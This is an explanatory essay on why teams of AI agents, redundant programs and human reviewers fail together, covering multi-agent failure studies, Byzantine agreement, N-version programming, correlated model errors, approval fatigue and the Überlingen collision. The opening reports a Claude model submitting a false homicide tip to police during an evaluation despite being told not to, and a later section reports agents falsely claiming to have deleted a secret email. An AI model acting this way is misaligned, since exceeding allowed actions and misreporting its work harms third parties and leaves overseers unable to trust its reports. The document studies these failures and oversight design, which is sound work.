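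Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They already had the tip but had no reason to search for it. The record identifying its author was in Anthropic's logs, so neither organisation could have discovered the problem through its routine work unless someone read them.

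Burgess argues that the receiver of a message ultimately decides what to do with it, and should plan for unreliable senders. The police department said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. Both positions have merit, because only the police can decide how to filter their tips and only Anthropic could have kept its model from submitting forms. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

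### How teams of agents fail

Failures outside the laboratory become known only when someone finds them, so they are weak evidence of how often teams of agents go wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) looks for patterns of failure in seven systems in which several agents share a job such as writing software, solving mathematics problems or operating apps. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human experts first worked through 150 records of such jobs and agreed on 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied these labels to more than 1,600 records.

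| Kind of failure | Share of failures found |
|---|---|
| System design, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents, such as drifting off the task or not asking for clarification | 32% |
| Checking, such as stopping too early or approving wrong results | 24% |

In one record, an agent operating a phone app had information that the login name had to be a phone number but didn't pass it on to the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in with an email address. Such withholding made up less than 1% of failures, and ignoring what another agent had written made up about 2%. A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action was more common, at 13%, but this can also happen to an agent working alone.

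Missing, incomplete or wrong verification was far more common, at 17%. One system wrote a chess program, and its checking agent confirmed that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. The shares suggest that a team is more likely to let an error through at a check than to lose a fact between two agents. But they cover only errors that left a visible trace. If an agent invents a plausible number and the others use it without any visible problem, someone reading the record could easily miss it.

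*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, covers newer models, Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and control of their own computers. Some researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper gives no failure rates, but two of the eleven cases it describes concern how agents rely on one another.

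In one case, a researcher asked two agents to relay each other's messages. Neither agent had a rule for ending the conversation, and each treated a new message as a reason to send another, much as ARPANET nodes in 1980 kept accepting and forwarding the same three status messages. The agents' exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, though the cost was small.

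In the other case, an agent tried to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for that, so it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server. The researchers found several such false reports of success. A person who receives one can check whether the email is gone, but an agent waiting for the deletion would normally go on to its next step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, noted that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Systems with this weakness are likely to leave a false report early in a job uncorrected.

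### When does another agent help?

Companies use teams of agents because the agents can divide a large job and review one another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) tested when this helps. The study covered 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families. Every combination had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

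| Structure | How the agents work | Error amplification | Average reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 1 | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work apart and a program joins their results | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss their results with one another | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results | 4.4 | 27.7 |
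| Hybrid | A coordinator reviews, and agents also talk directly | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The multiples in the third column can't be plain ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed at least 37% of the tasks in every benchmark, so no team's failure rate could have been even three times as high. The multiples are a better guide to how the structures rank than to how many more filter orders would go wrong. The ranking makes sense because in the independent structure nothing compares the results before a program joins them.

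A coordinator helped most with missing information, cutting omissions of relevant context from as much as 25% to 8%. Numerical errors that build up from step to step fell only from as much as 24% to 18%, so a coordinator is less of a safeguard against a wrong replacement interval.

Whether teams did better overall than single agents depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, the success rate rose from 35% for a single agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator. On web research, discussion among agents raised it from 32% to 35%. On planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, succeeding between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with 57% for single agents.

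Adding agents stopped helping or did harm once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues later tested their findings on GPT-5.2, and four of their five principles held. Models in late 2026 solve many more tasks alone, so if the threshold still applies, the tasks that benefit from a team are now harder than those in the study.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a larger gain. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4, with helpers on Claude Sonnet 4, did 90% better on the company's own research tests than Opus 4 alone. The team did best on questions it could split into many searches. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In a separate test of web research, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Part of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing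 more work, which is still useful if the answer is worth the cost of the extra tokens.

### Failures without an attacker

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that can go wrong among AI agents. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together; in conflict, agents with different goals harm one another; and in collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete. None of these requires anyone to intend harm. The filter order is a case of miscoordination, since all three agents were trying to buy the right number. Pricing programs could collude without their owners knowing, if each learned that undercutting the other never raises its profits.

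The report also lists seven factors that make these outcomes more likely.

| Risk factor | What it means | Does it need a malicious party? |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents have different information | No |
| Network effects | Connections spread errors or changes widely | No |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | No |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions amplify one another | No |
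| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | No |
| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that no member has | No |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attack | Usually |

Two experiments in the report show how accidents of this kind happen. In the first, pairs of models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in a described traffic scene. Models trained on the driving conventions of different countries failed in 77.5% of cases, compared with 5% for models without that training, even though each convention works well if everyone uses it. In the second, language models took turns rewriting news articles, and accuracy on questions about the original facts fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

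Both experiments used models that are now old. The eight rewrites are also a harsh test because no agent could see the original article, which a real team can usually provide.

### Structured handovers

Agents can fill in a form instead of writing a note. For the filters, the form might require the interval in days, the exact product model, the source, and a label of "measured", "quoted" or "estimated". Ordinary software can then reject incomplete forms and enforce rules, such as a ban on spending more than $10,000 based on an estimate. The label passes unchanged to the purchasing agent, so the planner can no longer lose the word "probably" when it summarises.

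The agents in MetaGPT, a system that Hong, Zhuge and colleagues introduced in 2023, exchange standard documents, such as requirements and interface designs, while they write software. In a small test against ChatDev, whose agents mainly talk to one another, MetaGPT's programs scored 3.75 out of 4 for running properly and needed 0.83 human corrections on average, while ChatDev's scored 2.25 and needed 2.5. The two systems differ in other ways, so the documents may not account for all of the difference in results.

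Cemri and colleagues compared the same systems running on GPT-4o. MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer failures in design and in alignment between agents, but about one and a half times as many in checking. This is consistent with forms improving communication without making their contents true, since an agent that invents an interval can also label it "quoted".

Requiring a strict format can also make models reason less well, as Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. An agent can avoid much of this loss by working in ordinary language first and filling in the form afterwards, but it may copy something wrongly in that extra step.

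### Keeping track of sources

A figure labeled "quoted" can be checked if it comes with a source. The researcher would have to attach the page's address and the exact passage that gives the interval. A simple program could then open the page and search for the passage, without a language model. If "30 days" isn't there, the figure isn't passed on. The search will still succeed if the passage is about a different filter, and catching that error requires reading the page.

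An agent that receives a claim with a citation from another agent shouldn't treat the citation as proof, because the source may not support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined four AI search services and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Today's services are better than those of 2023.

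Source records also help people find where an error began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure records from 127 multi-agent systems and used language models to look for the cause. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step where it went wrong was right only 14.2% of the time. If every figure had a source attached, an investigator could trace the 2,400 filters back to the researcher's note without guessing. The record would also show when two agents' reports rely on the same page, so the planner wouldn't count one measurement twice, as cars A and B did with the truck.

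Anthropic's research system uses a simpler form of the same idea. Its helper agents can save their full results as files and send the lead agent only a reference, so the lead agent can open the original when it needs a detail. Anthropic recommends this to avoid a "game of telephone". The method works only if the lead agent opens the file, and Anthropic doesn't report how many errors it prevents.

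### Independent verification

A checking agent can improve results considerably. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how teams performed when deliberate mistakes were put into individual agents' work. Teams with a leader above two agents who consulted each other lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the two other arrangements. When agents could challenge one another and an added inspector reviewed and corrected messages, the teams recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. However, mistakes inserted by researchers may be easier to spot than the plausible ones a model makes by itself.

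Cemri and colleagues got a more modest result with ChatDev. Clearer roles raised the share of programs that worked from 25% to 34%, and a redesigned process with a check against the overall goal raised it to 41%. The tests used GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably do better with or without the extra check.

The value of a check depends on what the checker looks at. If it receives only the plan for the filters, it can confirm that 12 × 200 is 2,400 and approve the order. It has to look up the interval itself to find the error, preferably before seeing the researcher's answer. This roughly doubles the work in that step, so it makes sense only for the few figures that determine a large purchase. A second agent running on the same model may also guess 30 days and agree with the first.

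## Can several machines catch one another's errors?

A group of machines can catch its members' errors only if the working machines end up with the same information, even when a faulty one sends conflicting messages, and if they don't all make the same mistake. Computer scientists worked out how to share information reliably around 1980. Avoiding shared mistakes has proved much harder, for human programmers and for language models. For example, when two agents running on the same model both guess that a filter lasts 30 days, the second guess adds almost no evidence, because whatever misled one agent would probably mislead the other too.

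### Why three machines aren't enough

Suppose a sensor in a vehicle sends either "brake" or "go" to two computers, and any one of the three devices may have a Byzantine fault. The working computers must act on the same value, and if the sensor works, that value must be the one the sensor sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), posed this as a story about army generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.

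Each computer sends the other the value it received from the sensor, to expose conflicting messages. The table shows what computer 1 receives in two cases.

| Faulty device | Sensor's message to computer 1 | Value that computer 2 passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Computer 2 | Brake | Go |
| Sensor | Brake | Go |

Computer 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to do the same thing in both. If computer 2 is faulty, the sensor works and computer 1 must brake, so computer 1 must also brake when the sensor is faulty. But in that case the sensor sent "go" to computer 2, which by the same reasoning has to go. The two working computers then do opposite things, and further rounds of messages don't help.

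A third computer solves the problem. Each computer passes the sensor's value to the other two and acts on the majority of the three values it holds. If computer 3 is faulty, computers 1 and 2 each hold the sensor's value twice and can ignore whatever computer 3 sent. If the sensor is faulty and sends "brake", "go" and "go", all three computers end up with those three values, so they all go.

In general, a system needs at least 3*m* + 1 machines to tolerate *m* faulty ones, so tolerating two faults takes at least seven. To see why six machines aren't enough, suppose they were. Then three computers could each run the programs of two machines. A fault in one computer would affect at most two programs, and the rest would still agree. The three computers would therefore tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

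This protection requires many messages. With Lamport and colleagues' algorithm, four machines need 9 messages to agree on a single value and seven machines need 156, if each message travels separately.

Signatures reduce the number of machines needed to tolerate one fault to three. If the sensor signs its messages and each computer forwards the signed copy, a faulty computer can't change "go" to "brake" without being detected. If the sensor signs both values, each computer receives both messages, so both can detect that the sensor is faulty and apply the same default, such as braking. A signature from node 50 would probably also have exposed the dropped bits on the ARPANET, since a node passing on the update couldn't have computed a new signature for the altered version.

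The signature can be simple if it only has to guard against accidents. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping only the last binary digits of the result. A broken computer that doesn't have the number would produce a valid signature only by luck. But all their methods require a machine to detect when a message is missing, which in practice requires time limits and synchronised clocks.

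The agreed value can still be wrong. The paper points out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution guarantees only that "all processors use the same input value". If car A's satellite receiver is 10 metres off, four computers in car B can all agree on the wrong position. The paper's remedy is to add separate input devices, such as a second radar, which helps only if the devices don't all go wrong together.

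### What one shared cause does to three checkers

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors, and any of them can raise an alarm. An error then gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of errors get through.

Now suppose half of each checker's misses share one cause, such as a misleading page that all three consult. That cause makes all three miss the same 5% of errors. Each checker independently misses about 5.3% of the other 95%, so only another 0.01% of all errors get past all three. In total, about 5% of errors get through, 50 times as many as if all the checkers' misses were independent.

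| Three checkers | Each one misses | All of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10% | 0.1% |
| Half of the misses shared | 10% | 5% |
| The same, with seven more checkers | 10% | 5% |
| The same, but with no independent misses | 5% | 5% |
| The same, but with the shared cause half as common | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Adding checkers or removing their individual weaknesses makes almost no difference once a common cause dominates. Reducing the shared cause does.

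### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1970s, engineers proposed protecting software against bugs by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then choosing the output by a vote among the versions. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

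Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would produce by chance. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

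Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The researchers attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification.

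Algirdas Avizienis, who helped develop N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual process, classroom programmers, too little testing and a small problem. In their later study, six teams produced programs with 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. They concluded that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults in the earlier experiment.

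Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and that the students had already tested their own programs. These programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Counting identical faults isn't enough to show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The later UCLA study didn't report a test of independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

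The reply is persuasive on independence, partly because *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, reached the same conclusion. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that study. The critics had a point about scale, since both sides had used small programs written by students. Nobody had run a controlled comparison to test whether a stricter process reduces joint failures.

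Voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on about 700 of the million tests on average, while a set of three failed on about 40, about a seventeenth as many. A safety calculation that used the programs' individual failure rates and assumed independent failures would have predicted about one failure for a set of three, less than a five-hundredth as many as for a single program.

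### The same experiment with AI programmers

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, which limited the method mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap and revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

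More than half of these programs never failed in a million tests. The others failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them.

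Changing the programming language or the agent system didn't remove the mistake. An agent that gets the geometry wrong makes the same error in Pascal and in Rust. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting is good at removing an error peculiar to one machine but useless against an error that most of the voters share. One very poor program failed on 10,469 tests, yet no set of three that included it failed on more than 419. The sets that failed 419 times did almost as badly as a typical faulty program, probably because two of their members had made the circle mistake.

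The specification is itself a shared source of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that however many AI models build and test a program, they judge it against a specification that they didn't write and can't question. In the interceptor experiment, the specification didn't define how to measure an angle. Ron and colleagues found that programs written with one Gemini model failed on borderline cases because they measured the angle differently from the reference program.

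### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, answered by 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

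Shared errors matter most when one model judges another. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Panels of judges are supposed to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The value of such a panel depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical:

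effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

The panel's nine judges had a correlation of φ = 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

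Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the majority of 100 people isn't always wrong. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models was worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Panels of people were worth roughly four to six votes by a similar estimate.

Newer models also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because 17 problems are a small sample and a mistake in the answer key would look like a universal failure.

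Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose, for example, that four errors reach three checkers, and each checker misses two of them.

| | Checker 1 misses | Checker 2 misses | Checker 3 misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | Errors 1 and 2 | Errors 1 and 3 | Errors 1 and 4 | Error 1 |
| Group Y | Errors 1 and 2 | Errors 1 and 3 | Errors 2 and 3 | None |

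In both groups, any two checkers have exactly one missed error in common. A company that measured only pairs would rate the groups as equally safe, but group Y catches every error and group X misses a quarter of them.

A majority vote can also discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Identifying the best model for a new task, though, requires questions whose answers are already known.

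### A different maker or a better checker?

Buying the second model from another company is the easiest way to seek diversity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what this gains, using 15 models whose developers have published their internal parameters. They looked at how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

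both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of ρ = 0.36, the average the researchers found for models from the same family, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. With ρ = 0.26, the average across families, this falls to 8.2%. If the company instead keeps the correlation at 0.36 but finds models that each accept only 10% of false claims, it falls to 4.2%. In this example, using more accurate models reduces shared errors far more than using models from different families.

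The measured gain from mixing model families was even smaller. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading their verdicts from their internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Models from different families sometimes had higher error rates, which cancelled the benefit of their errors being less correlated.

Choosing models by measured differences instead of by maker hasn't reduced shared errors much either. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups of models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

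Mixing models can help. Chen found that when models were of similar quality, a varied group did better than one with more closely correlated errors. Problems arise when a company adds a weaker model for the sake of variety, or assumes that models with different brand names make independent errors.

### Changing the method or the evidence

A checker can look for errors by asking a model about the opposite claim instead of repeating the original question. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and software can detect the contradiction without knowing which claim is false. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models accepted in their written answers. It can't detect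 the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

The filter order can be checked by a different method, such as searching the manufacturer's page, or against different data, such as last year's order. Neither check depends on what a language model has learned about filters. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) proposes a related rule for AI agents: the process that proposes an action shouldn't be its only approver and auditor. DeBardeleben argues for this design but doesn't test it in an experiment, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that a separate approver also needs separate evidence.

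Vehicles in different positions can get different evidence, but a simple vote can waste it. Suppose a car close to a crossing is right 95% of the time about whether a pedestrian is there, while four distant cars are right 60% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, a majority of the five is right only about 80% of the time. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) also conclude that majority voting doesn't always make a group of vehicles more reliable. They rank the vehicles by qualities such as distance and viewing angle, and a vehicle changes its conclusion only if the better-placed ones it consults all contradict it. The ranking works if those qualities reflect accuracy, but it would put car A near the top if A were closest to the pedestrian, even if its satellite receiver were 10 metres off.

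Using different kinds of sensor addresses that problem more directly, because a reflected satellite signal doesn't affect a camera and low sun doesn't interfere with radar. But if car B uses a faulty satellite position to map everything its camera and radar detect, both sensors' detections will appear in the same wrong place. To find a shared fault like this, engineers have to trace each sensor's data up to the final decision. The Cambrian signalling similarly needed separate paths for its upload and its display.

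| What differs | Measured effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers (Knight and Leveson) | Voting cut average failures from about 700 to 40 per million tests | About 40 times the failures that independence predicts |
| AI agents, models and languages (Ron and colleagues) | Voting cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million tests | The same geometric mistake in all three languages |
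| Model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | Error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 | Almost as many false claims that both models accepted |
| Method, by testing opposite claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | Exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in written answers | Consistent mistakes |

### How to test a group of checkers

A company can cheaply detect a large common cause of missed errors by giving its checkers errors that it already knows about. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, there will usually be no error in a test of 100 that all three miss. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, all three will miss about five. The test errors have to be as plausible as real ones.

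Such a test can't prove the very low failure rates that some systems require. For critical aircraft systems, US regulators have in practice asked for no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of running a single system. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at that level. An engineer who multiplies three small failure rates to reach one in a billion is relying on that assumption.

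## Would human review catch these failures?

People don't share a language model's training or a satellite receiver's errors, so a human reviewer could catch a mistake that several machines have all missed. But review takes time. If a company's programs make 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the company needs about 83 hours of review a day, or 14 people who can each concentrate for six hours.

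Thirty seconds is long enough to confirm that an order for 2,400 filters matches the plan, but not to find out how long a filter lasts. If a proper check takes five minutes, the company needs about 139 reviewers. It also needs enough of them at peak times. If half of the day's decisions arrive within two hours, 21 people have to work without a pause for those two hours, even at 30 seconds per decision.

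### When the cars all asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also send remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits until they answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

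In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) said that some signals had failed by noon but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports from a city hearing that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

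Waymo's accounts don't include the number of requests or of staff on duty, but a made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose 20 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars get an answer almost at once. At 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes.

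Normally, cars need help at different times, so a small staff can assist them all. The San Francisco power outage caused Waymo's cars to request help at the same time, and this common-cause failure overloaded the human reviewers too. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called it an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

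Waymo responded by reducing review. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment. It now tells cars when a region has lost power so that they ask less often, and it alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Fewer confirmations make sense if the cars handle dark signals well by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, but Waymo doesn't report how many of them its staff had confirmed.

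### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

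Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them. But by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

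| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the program's, they would have refused about 16. Some dangerous commands therefore seem to be hard for both people and programs to recognise. A reviewer who saw only a few requests a day might do better because they would be less tired.

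Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the test results. In sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the difference.

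### Automation bias

A reviewer can go wrong on the first request if the machine's answer influences their own. Bengio and colleagues define automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. One way to measure it, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is to have people make a judgement, show them wrong advice and count how often they abandon a correct answer. This excludes mistakes they would have made anyway.

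*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public. Participants did an identification task with advice from an AI system, after five practice rounds with feedback. In easy cases where the advice was wrong, the odds that someone followed it were about 61% lower in the West Point group, after adjustment for factors such as age, practice scores and trust in AI. For example, if 30% of the public followed the wrong advice, about 14% of otherwise similar people at West Point would. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

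The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether reviewers correct it. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Reviewers are therefore likely to let more errors through if they can approve with one click but must write a reason to refuse.

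Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker in the three that tested experts on realistic tasks. A purchasing manager who has to answer for a $96,000 order would probably check it more carefully than a paid tester would, but expertise doesn't give the manager more time to review orders.

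### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Even an attentive person can make matters worse by overriding one of two machines that are coordinating with each other. This happened above the German town of Überlingen, where a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane collided at night, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. Each device tracks the other aircraft through its radio replies. If a collision threatens, the two devices coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each issues its crew an instruction to climb or descend, called a "resolution advisory". The pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, so they can refuse it.

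BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend". The crew complies. | TCAS: "climb". The crew has just begun to descend. | Finishes the instruction |
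| 21:35:03 | Descending | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Descending | Doesn't notice the report |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb" | Radar display first clearly shows the Boeing's descent |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and the controller had given the Boeing no instruction to change height. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a "climb" instruction, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Either TCAS's plan or the controller's would probably have prevented the collision if both aircraft had followed it.

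| Plan | Boeing | Tupolev | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Descends | Climbs | They move apart |
| Controller | Stays level | Descends | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| A mixture of the two | Descends | Descends | They collide |

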